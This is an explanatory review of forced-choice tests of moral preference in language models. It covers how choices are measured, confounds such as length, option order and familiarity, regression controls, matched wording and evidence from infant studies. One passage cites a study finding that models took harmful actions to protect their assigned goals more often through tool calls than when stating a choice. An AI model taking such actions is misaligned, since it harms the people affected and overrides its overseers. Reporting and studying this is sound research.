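# Forced-choice tests of moral preference in language models: confounds and controls

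## What the tests ask and what is inferred from the answers

A forced-choice test of moral preference presents a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with two acts, outcomes or verdicts and requires it to pick one. The tester asks the model many such questions, or items, and treats the pattern of picks as evidence of what the model prefers or values. Psychologists and economists used forced choices to study people long before researchers applied them to language models. The method is also convenient for testing language models because the whole answer can be one digit or letter, which a script can count.

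Interest in forced-choice tests has grown because organisations already use language models as decision aids in hiring, medicine, law and criminal justice. In these fields one moral value routinely has to give way to another, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, found 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, with the number doubling about every 14 months. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. A test of preference often has no reference answer. Reasonable people may disagree about its options, and the tester wants to know which one the model tends to choose.

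Testers usually don't let models abstain. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models chose between a selfish option, a generous one and a balanced one. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so the researchers removed it.

### From a prompt to a choice

The following item is made up for illustration: "Which is morally worse? (1) A man kicks his dog. (2) A man forges his late mother's signature to claim her pension." The tester adds an instruction to reply with the number only and sends the full text, called the prompt, to the model.

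A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token.

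Because "1" and "2" are single tokens, the whole choice happens in one step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.24, and spreads the remaining 0.04 over everything else it might have written. The tester discards the remainder and rescales:

P(1 chosen) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75

Wasson and colleagues used this method on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. Rescaling discarded little probability, because the two labels together held on average more than 98% of it in every model and 99.99% in three of them. The method needs only one query per prompt, and the same prompt always returns the same number. It does require access to the probabilities, which Anthropic does not provide for Claude, so the study excluded Claude. The researchers state that treating the probability of a first token as the model's preference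 is an assumption.

The alternative is to sample many replies from the model and count them. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this with 28 models, several of which did not expose their token probabilities. They sampled replies at a temperature of 1, matched each reply to one of the two actions using fixed rules, and took each action's share of the replies as an estimate of its probability. The estimate has sampling error. If the true probability is 0.75, the share in a hundred replies will typically fall within about four percentage points of it. Sampling works on any model and allows replies in full sentences, but researchers must then decide how to count a reply such as "both are terrible, but perhaps the first".

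Answer probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of one question. With reasoning switched off, the model must reply with only "A" or "B". With reasoning switched on, it writes as much as it likes and finishes with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and the researchers take the letter after the marker. By then the reasoning has largely settled which letter will follow, so the letter's probability reflects only that one train of reasoning, and the tester has to sample repeatedly to learn how often the model chooses A.

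The methods can give different results. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-token probabilities differed substantially from models' generated answers. In its own experiments, the same conflict led to harmful actions more often when the model acted through a tool call (a command to other software) than when it stated a choice between two options. A report that a model "chose (1)" therefore needs to specify how the choice was measured.

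### The main formats

In the dog and pension item, the model chooses which of two acts is worse. Wasson and colleagues built their whole test from questions like this. They paired one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating a different moral principle such as loyalty, fairness or physical care, and told the model to choose the situation "you think is morally worse". In a related type of test, the model chooses what to do. In one scenario from Scherrer and colleagues, a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the street and can either slow down or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In another, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Their survey has 687 items like the first, with an obvious answer, and 680 like the second, without one. Each item appears in three wordings and two orders.

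In other tests, the model chooses whom to save. For example, a driverless car that cannot stop must hit either one child or two elderly pedestrians. This format comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with human participants. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave it to 52 models, which had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), the model instead names the person to sacrifice, so a "win" in the data means that the person was chosen for sacrifice.

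A tester can also describe a single act and ask the model to choose between two verdicts on it, as in "Is it wrong to read a partner's messages in secret? Answer yes or no." Some testers instead give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Reading a partner's messages in secret is morally", and compare the probabilities of "acceptable" and "wrong" as the next word.

The last common format is a question about which of two outcomes the model prefers, with no mention of morality. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They told the model that two of these were observations about the world and asked which of the implied worlds it would prefer, A or B. Any moral content has to come from the outcomes, and the question gives no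 grounds for choosing between them.

### What testers conclude from the choices

The weakest conclusion a tester can draw is that the model answers regularly, meaning that it gives the same answer to the same item or that its answers across many items follow a pattern. Such regularity is easy to establish and means little by itself. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found it in choices with no moral content. They asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented city names, using fifty paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and showing every pair in both orders. The larger number won between 70% and 79% of the time across the models. Four of the five models chose names that begin with a vowel over names that do not about three times in four. One model, Claude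 Haiku 4.5, also chose whichever name came first in 82% of comparisons.

Saying that the model has a preference is a stronger claim. It requires the regularity to depend on the content of the options and to persist when their order or wording changes. Haiku's tendency to choose the first name fails this condition, while its tendency to choose large numbers meets it. Decision theorists usually also require the choices to be complete, so that any two options can be compared, and transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Choices with both properties can be summarised by a utility function U, which assigns each option a number so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. Mazeika and colleagues fitted such functions, with an allowance for noise, to the choices of 23 models. They found that in the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples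 of options were cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

However, that conclusion relies on a minimal definition of preference. A rule that always picks the text with fewer words, applied to texts of different lengths, makes choices that are complete and transitive (if it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C). A utility function fits these choices perfectly if utility is the negative of the word count. This is no evidence that *Utility Engineering* measured length, which would be an odd explanation for choices over such varied outcomes. But coherence alone is not enough to distinguish a value system from a much simpler rule. Wasson and colleagues accept the same limit on their own test of transitivity, since a model may produce consistently ordered choices through a process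 with no moral content.

A model evaluates the options if it picks one because of how good or bad the thing described is. A preference alone doesn't show this, since someone can prefer the number 700 to the number 12 without thinking 700 is better. For the dog and pension item, the claim would be that the model's answer depends on how bad each act is. Its answers would then differ from those it gives when asked which act is more common or which makes the more vivid sentence.

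Moral evaluation is only one kind of evaluation, because an act can be bad in many ways. A model might rank kicking an animal below forging a claim because the kick is repulsive, or rank the forgery lower because it carries a longer prison sentence. The first evaluation is closer to disgust and the second to law. To count as moral, an evaluation has to rest on things like the animal's pain, its helplessness or the dishonesty of the claim.

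Researchers differ in how cautiously they word their conclusions. Scherrer and colleagues write of "moral beliefs" encoded in the models, but they put "choose" in quotation marks and note that researchers dispute whether language models have agency. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto write of moral judgments and moral preferences without that caution. Both studies use the same kind of data, a table of picks between two options. Such data can show a regularity in the picks, but only the design of the test can support the further conclusion that the regularity reflects moral evaluation.

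### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors, gave UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, an example of what counts as relevant. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent judge should therefore take the party into account and ignore the day.

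In the pedestrian scenario, a rule with no competence can still perform perfectly. The right answer, "I slow down and wait for the pedestrian", has eight words, and the wrong answer, "I accelerate and hit the pedestrian", has six, so a rule that always took the longer option would get this item right. The same rule would fail if the braking were described more briefly than the collision. The difference between performance and competence matters in practice because competence, Haas and colleagues argue, is what allows anyone to predict how a model will behave in future cases.

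Even performance is hard to score on the dog and pension item, because thoughtful people could pick either answer. Kicking the dog causes pain to a creature that cannot defend itself. The forgery is planned, dishonest and criminal, and takes money the man has no right to, but it physically hurts nobody. With no agreed answer to check against, the tester has only the pick and whatever can be learned about what produced it.

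### The infants and the helpful puppet

Developmental psychologists have been arguing over the same problem in infants for almost twenty years. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants of 6 and 10 months a wooden character with eyes that repeatedly failed to climb a hill. On some trials a helper pushed the climber to the top from below, and on others a hinderer pushed it down from above. When the infants were then offered the two characters, most reached for the helper. Infants cannot explain why they reached, so the experiment is a forced choice in much the same sense as a test that a language model answers with one digit.

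The researchers interpreted the infants' reaching as social evaluation, which they suggested may be a foundation for moral thought. To try to rule out the simpler explanation that infants just like things that go up, they replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants then chose the character that pushed the block up as often as the one that pushed it down.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed another difference between the two displays. The climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill after being helped but did not bounce after being hindered. They varied where the climber bounced. When it bounced only at the top, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer, and when it bounced in both places, the infants split 8 to 8. The bounce was a confound,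 a difference between the options, other than their moral content, that could have produced the same choice. Varying the bounce was a control, a change to the test that removes a confound or measures its effect.

But the new films also changed the climber's eyes. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, pointed out that the original climber's eyes were fixed on the hilltop, whereas the pupils in the critics' version were loose and mostly pointed downhill, so infants may not have understood what the climber wanted. She filmed the scenes again. With the gaze fixed uphill and no bounce, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. With the bounce and no fixed gaze, 12 of 25 did. The groups were small, but this is decent evidence that the bounce alone does not explain the infants' preference for the helper.

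A much larger study did not find the effect. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* and analysed data from 567. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In the control with an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The question remains open. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) cite meta-analyses that include the failed replications and still favour a preference for helpers. In their own online experiment, which used a different puppet scene, 11-month-olds looked more at the helper.

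Small samples need not be an issue with language models, because a tester can put one item to a model thousands of times, while a baby makes one choice and gets tired. The problems with the bounce and the loose pupil still apply, since rewriting an item to remove one difference between the options may introduce another.

The dog and pension item has at least four such differences. "A man kicks his dog" has five words and its rival has eleven. It is printed first and labelled "1". It is also more familiar, because kicking a dog is a stock example of cruelty and few people have read about that particular forgery. And it is probably the more likely text. A model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. No factor exceeds one, so extra words can never raise the product. If, for illustration, each word had a probability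 of one in ten, the short sentence would be a million times more probable than the long one. A model could give (1) a probability of 0.75 because it weighed the dog's pain against the fraud, or because it leaned towards the shorter, earlier, more familiar or more probable text.

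## Surface features of the options

Length is the easiest difference to remove from the dog and pension item. Length, spelling, sound and the size of an incidental number are surface features, meaning properties of the text with no moral weight. A surface feature has decided a choice if writing the same content differently would have led the model to pick the other option. Choices with no moral content show how strong these features can be.

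### Numbers, names and invented cities

Blumer and colleagues kept their options short because the words in longer texts interact, which makes it hard to tell what drove a choice. They drew 200 random numbers between 0 and 999, took the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names from the 2020 US census, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 199 fictional city names. Within each domain, they arranged the options in a random circle and paired each one with its two neighbours, which gave about 200 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, so each model made about 20,000 comparisons per domain.

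The researchers then drew up a list of 29 features. Some apply only to numbers, such as being prime. Others apply to words, such as length, alphabetical position, an initial vowel, or the share of soft "bouba" letters rather than hard "kiki" ones (people tend to match the made-up word "bouba" to round shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones). A feature's win rate is the share of comparisons won by the option that has the feature, or has more of it. The calculation leaves out pairs in which the options tie. A rate of 0.5 means the feature makes no difference.

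| Feature | Options | Win rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Numbers | 0.70–0.79 |
| Prime | Numbers | 0.60–0.73 |
| Multiple of 10 | Numbers | 0.37–0.52 |
| Starts with a vowel | First names | 0.60–0.76 |
| Starts with a vowel | Cities | 0.53–0.64 |
| More "bouba" letters | First names | 0.53–0.62 |
| Longer | First names | 0.48–0.56 |
| Longer | Cities | 0.39–0.43 |

Length had little effect on which of two first names was chosen, but the shorter of two city names was chosen about six times in ten. A tester therefore can't assume that the effect of length measured on one kind of text will be the same for another.

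Some of these rates could be due to chance. If a model ranks all 200 numbers by a preference unrelated to palindromes, palindromes will still sit a little high or low in the ranking, and their win rate will differ from 0.5. To see how large this difference can be, Blumer and colleagues shuffled the options into 25,000 random rankings, used each ranking to decide every comparison, and recorded the win rates. In one simulated ranking, palindromes won only 32% of the time. Larger numbers never won more than 55% in the three rankings that the researchers list separately, so the models' much higher rates are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also used the number of pairs as their sample size, rather than the 20,000 comparisons, because asking about one pair a hundred times gives a lot of information about that pair but very little about numbers in general.

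A language model wrote the 50 wordings of the question. If they were interchangeable, a feature's win rate would vary between them only by sampling noise. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it varied by more than that in all 21 cases the researchers plotted. Gemini 3 Flash varied less, and its variation on numbers and first names was no larger than noise. Some of the effects are easy to understand, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly giving the name that comes first in the alphabet when the question was "which one would you put first?" It is harder to explain why wordings with a judging or deciding verb, such as "deem" or "opt for", brought out stronger preferences than wordings about taste or feeling.

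Wording also changed how coherent the answers were. Only 0.2% of the choices between numbers contradicted a single overall ranking when the question was "which one would you put first?", compared with a third when it was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The model apparently treated the question that produced the most coherent answers as a request to sort, which is another reason not to read coherence as a sign of values.

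### From first names to moral acts

None of these items is moral, so they do not show that models condemn people according to the first letter of their names. A sentence about a wrongful act has many more surface features than a first name, including a verb, a tense, an order of clauses, and perhaps a name and a sum of money. Any of these could matter, but the sentence also gives the model a reason to choose, which a pair like 301 and 289 does not.

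How much a surface feature matters depends on how close the choice is without it. Statisticians measure such effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing an option. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.69, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. So a feature that hardly matters when one act is plainly worse can decide a close case, and researchers deliberately include close cases in tests of moral preference.

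The best evidence on real moral material suggests that small edits have little effect on models' verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had four models assign the blame, then made small changes to each post, such as removing a sentence, altering the weather or adding an irrelevant remark. These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. The same models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when they read the identical post again, so the edits had little or no effect beyond noise. Retelling the story from a more neutral point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, as expected from the log-odds. But the posts were at least 1,000 characters long, so a small edit altered little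 of the text. It would alter a larger share of a one-sentence option, and a forced-choice test also puts two texts of different length side by side.

Most measurements of length bias in side-by-side comparisons come from language models judging which of two answers to a question is better, and the results disagree. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges had a length bias below 0.011, which is close to none. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which measured bias on a different scale, three of five models clearly favoured an answer that was longer but no better, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers, but marked answers down for obvious filler.

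That last result suggests that the studies differ because extra words help when they sound informative and hurt when they sound empty. Extra words in a description of a wrong usually add details, which may make the act look worse. In the dog and pension item, length could then favour the forgery, the opposite of what a simple preference for short text would produce. A tester has to measure the direction of the length effect for each model and each kind of item.

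### Separating features by regression

Win rates can't show which of two related features is at work. Larger numbers tend to have larger digit sums, so a model that cares only about size will also seem to like large digit sums. Pairs in which the features come apart hold the answer. For example, 301 is larger than 289, but its digits add up to 4 against 19. Logistic regression uses all such pairs at once. It gives each feature i a coefficient β and adds up the differences between options A and B:

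s = β₁(x₁A − x₁B) + β₂(x₂A − x₂B) + …

P(A chosen) = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

Here s is the log-odds of choosing A, and x₁A is the value of the first feature for option A, for instance 1 if A is the shorter option and 0 if not. Suppose a tester fits this formula to many choices and finds a coefficient of 0.8 for "shorter". If two options are equal on every other listed feature, the model chooses the shorter one with probability e^0.8 / (1 + e^0.8) = 2.23 / 3.23 = 0.69, instead of 0.5.

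The same arithmetic applies to the dog and pension item, where the invented model chose the kick with a probability of 0.75, or log-odds of 1.1. If shortness supplies 0.8 of that, the remaining 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.57, which is a slight preference rather than a clear one.

However, a regression can remove only the features that someone thought of. Blumer and colleagues started from known features and asked Gemini to suggest more, and they don't claim that their list is complete. Their city names had a pattern that such a list can miss. Gemini had invented the names in themed runs, such as four seasons in a row (Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood, Winterfell) or a long series of medieval trades. Under nearly every wording, the model favoured names from mythology and from the video game *The Sims 4* and disfavoured the trades. The researchers found this by reading the list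 of names, and counting vowels or syllables would not have revealed it. Testers who use a language model to write their moral scenarios should likewise read them in the order in which it produced them.

Another difficulty is more serious for moral items because it remains even when the tester has identified the right feature. The regression above assumes that options differ only in their listed features, but moral acts also differ in how bad they are, so each act needs its own badness term. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons can't then separate the badness of an act from a fixed feature of its text. For the dog and pension item, the log-odds of 1.1 could come entirely from badness, or from 0.3 of badness and 0.8 of shortness. They could also come from −0.4 of badness and 1.5 of shortness, in which case the model finds the forgery worse but the effect of shortness outweighs that difference.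 All three accounts predict the same answer. Adding other acts doesn't help, because changing the badness terms of all acts with short descriptions can always offset a change in the shortness coefficient.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of comparisons in which models judged answers to factual questions. Changing the length coefficient made no difference to how well the formula fitted, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Software will still report a coefficient, but its value comes from an assumption, usually that length has nothing to do with merit. Correcting for length on that assumption can do harm. On a collection of summaries for which human raters preferred longer ones, the correction lowered the models' success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. If grave wrongs take more words to describe than petty ones, correcting a moral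 test for length will remove some of the moral judgement along with the bias.

### Writing better options

The solution is to change the items. Xu and colleagues wrote a terse and an elaborate version of every answer and used a single merit term for both. This let them estimate the length coefficient from the data, and more answers made the estimate more precise.

A minimal pair is two texts that are identical except for one small change. For the kick, a tester can write "A man kicks his dog" and "A man who owns a dog gives that dog a kick". Both describe the same act, but the second has eleven words, as many as the forgery. The tester then asks the model to choose between each version and the forgery, keeping everything else the same. If the probability of choosing the kick drops from 0.75 with the short version to 0.57 with the long one, the phrasing accounts for the drop. Length may not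 be the only cause, since "gives that dog a kick" is also clumsier and perhaps milder, so a second padded version would be worth trying.

Blumer and colleagues checked their regression with near-minimal pairs, choosing options that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the rest. The regression predicted the new win rates with an average error of about 5 points for numbers and 8 for first names. The most surprising result was for multiples of 10, which won 37% to 52% of the time in the original comparisons but 31 to 35 points above 50% in the matched pairs. The models tended to choose primes and numbers with large digit sums, which probably hid a preference for round numbers, since a multiple of 10 is never prime and its final zero adds nothing to its digit sum. The matched figure needs some caution because any number divisible by both 2 and 5 is also divisible by 10,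 so no partner can match a multiple of 10 on the first two features and differ on the third.

The two options of a moral item describe different acts, so they can't differ by only one word, but they can match in length and sentence form. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas that psychologists had used to compare direct, personal killing with indirect killing. They suspected that careless differences in wording might have produced a well-known finding about the role of emotion. They brought the two kinds of dilemma to an average of 130 and 135 words, gave both versions of a dilemma nearly the same first three sentences, and removed "kill" and "save" from the closing question, because "kill" inclines people to do nothing and "save" inclines them to act.

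Matching lengths on average is enough when people judge one story at a time, but in a forced choice the lengths have to match within each item. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a test of whether language models act on their own moral judgements, keeps the two versions of each scenario within 15% of each other in length, counted in the tested model's tokens. To remove the temptation to do wrong without shortening the text, it replaces the tempting sentence with a dull one. A shared opening also helps. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of wrongs that psychologists use widely, begin alike, as in "You see a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin" and "You see a boy skipping to the front of the line" (quoted in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*).

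Rewritten in this way, the dog and pension item becomes:

(1) A man kicks his late mother's terrier to stop its barking.

(2) A man forges his late mother's signature to claim her pension.

Both sentences now have eleven words, the same structure, a reference to the mother's death and a stated purpose. However, the original kick had no motive, and the new one has a bad but understandable one. Hurting a pet that a dead parent left behind may also seem worse than hurting one's own. The comparison is fairer, but the tester should report that it involves a slightly different act.

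Matching reduces the differences the tester can see, and using several wordings guards against some of the others. A second version of the item might read "To stop the barking, a man boots his late mother's terrier" and "To claim the pension, a man fakes his late mother's signature". *Principled Under Pressure* gives each third-person scenario three paraphrases. The tester should paraphrase the question too, but keep "morally" in every version, because *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that the word itself affects how models internally separate moral sentences from others. The tester should report the spread across wordings as well as the average. An average probability of 0.57 indicates a weak preference if the results range from 0.52 to 0.61, but mostly reflects the wording if they range from 0.2 to 0.9.

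Testing only one wording can be badly misleading. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 4,442 requests of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly". They then put each request into 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. On average, the models gave one answer more than 65% of the time for about half of the direct requests, but only a quarter of those answers remained favourites across the scenarios. The small open model Olmo 3 still named the monarch in 93% of scenarios, whereas its favourite number, 42, fell from 73% of answers to 13%. These were open questions without moral content. A new scenario changes a question more than a paraphrase does, and in a moral test it may also change the right answer, so paraphrasing is safer there.

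The tester can fix or randomise incidental details such as names, towns and days of the week. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, a brain-stimulation study of moral judgement, fixed such details by using one sentence plan for its stories and always making the two characters the same gender, with names equally common in Belgium. Fixing a detail keeps it from favouring one act, but the result then holds only for that detail.

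With random assignment, the testing software draws the details afresh for each prompt. If the kicker were always Brad and the forger always Owen, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had reacted to the act or to the name, because models tend to favour names that begin with a vowel and names also differ in popularity. If the software draws two names and asks the item twice, with the names swapped the second time, a general preference for one name cancels out. The tester can also record the draws and estimate how strong the preference was. Random assignment works only for details that are incidental to the moral choice. In one of the dilemmas that Christensen and colleagues revised, the man whom the reader might sacrifice was the foreman of a nuclear plant suspected of breaking safety rules, which gave readers a reason to think he deserved it.

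Some differences remain after all of these controls. "Kicks" is a short, hard-sounding word and "forges" is a softer one, and no rewriting can give both acts the same verb. Matching the sentences word for word also doesn't make forging a dead woman's signature as familiar a wrong as kicking a dog.

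## Familiar acts, names and dilemmas

Even with matched wording, the familiarity of dog-kicking alone could make a model more likely to choose the kick. A model can also be familiar with a whole test item. If textbooks include a dilemma along with the answer most people give, the model can repeat that answer without weighing the options. These two problems need different evidence and different controls.

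### Popular names in factual questions

Most measurements of how strongly models favor familiar options use factual questions, which have a correct answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions. They measured each answer's popularity by the page views of its Wikipedia article. They then built several multiple-choice versions of each question, including one where all three wrong answers are more popular than the right one and one where all three are less popular. Twenty-two open models answered these questions.

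Wikipedia views measure how interested people are in something, which may differ from how often a model has read about it. To check, the researchers also computed a familiarity score from each model, the average log-probability of the tokens in a name:

Fam = (1/L) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … ]

Here L is the number of tokens, and each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose a model splits a famous name into two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −4.6 and −0.7, so the name scores the mean, −2.65. An obscure name with three tokens at 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1 scores −4.07. Dividing by L keeps a long name from scoring low just because it is long. The rank correlation between these scores and page views (1 if both rank the names in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated) averaged 0.70 across the models, from 0.51 in the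 smallest to 0.85 in the largest, so page views are a reasonable proxy for exposure.

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically favour popular options, but the study's design largely explains some of their most striking figures. In the version with popular wrong answers, models chose an option more popular than the correct answer in 99.8% of the errors examined. Almost no other result was possible, because every wrong answer in that version was more popular than the correct one. Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it barely differed between versions. On average, the 22 models answered 43.8% of questions correctly when the wrong answers were popular and 43.3% when they were unpopular. The researchers suggest that famous wrong answers can be easy to rule out because they don't fit the question.

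Some stronger models did lose accuracy. On 874 questions that need several steps of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% when the wrong answers were unpopular and 58.7% when they were popular, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. A loss of about nine points is large enough to matter in a moral test, where there may be no right answer to offset the effect of popularity.

Familiarity of this kind does seem to come from the training text. The OLMo models' training data is public, so Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could count how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in its 7.4 trillion tokens. They then asked two OLMo models which of two things was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. The ranking's correlation with the counts was 0.74 for the smaller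 model and 0.80 for the larger, compared with 0.61 and 0.75 when the models gave popularity scores between 0 and 1,000. Answering by exposure was not a mistake here, because the question was about popularity. But choices between two options, the format moral testers also use, reflected differences in exposure better than scores did.

Models also fall back on popularity when the question is about something else. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models' own figures gave the right order more often than their direct comparisons did. Fame often goes with size, as with Mount Everest, which is famous because it is the tallest mountain. To separate the two, the researchers drew a sample in which the larger item was the more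 popular one exactly half the time, whatever the order of the options and whether or not the model's own figures were right. In this sample, models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was also the more popular one. The order of the options had a larger effect than popularity. Larger models relied more on their own figures, and every model did so more when it wrote out its reasoning first.

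### Names and lives

Familiarity has a less consistent effect when no answer is correct. In Blumer and colleagues' comparisons of first names, names more common in the US population won 45% to 52% of the time, so being well known made almost no difference. Names more common among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, while those more common among babies born in 1960 won 34% to 42%. The models seem to have preferred fashionable names to familiar ones. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small open models which of two names best fits a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". The models preferred popular names, but the order of the options, the gender of the name and the generation it suggests had stronger effects.

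None of these choices was a moral one. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would ask a model whether to save a famous person or an unknown one, with everything else equal. Tests of whose life to save usually vary age, number or role instead. The closest result is in *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), where DeepSeek often saved one scientist rather than two people about whom the prompt gave no information, and justified this by the benefit to society. A scientist's job gives the model a reason to choose, even if a poor one. Fame would too, because a model that recognises a name has also learned what the person is famous for. This makes familiar acts easier to study than familiar people, since a cruel act can be rare without being any less cruel.

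### Dilemmas with a well-known answer

In the classic trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a track where it will kill one. All five frontier models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) judged pulling the lever permissible and labelled their reasoning utilitarian, meaning that it aims at the best overall outcome. The models may have weighed five lives against one, but their training data also includes decades of discussion in which most people give this answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that they did.

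Outside ethics, there is some direct evidence that models can reproduce a finding because they recognise the study. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language-model agents. Some of the well-known effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested recognition in moral judgement by editing published scenarios. Other researchers had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of these scenarios, so that the meaning changed but most of the text did not. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four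 models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| Scenario and edit | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
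| Closed the elevator door before an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. The edits moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the edited scenarios correlated at 0.99 with its ratings of the originals, which suggests that the edits had little effect on its ratings. The same correlation was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur. The differences between people and these last two models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

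The models may have read "shave" as a misprint of "shame", although the instructions warned both people and models that surprising words were not errors. A more serious limitation is that the average human rating can't be treated as the correct answer. People disagreed more about the edited scenarios than about most of the originals, and some edits produced sentences that are hard to judge. The study also used ratings rather than forced choices, and its models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

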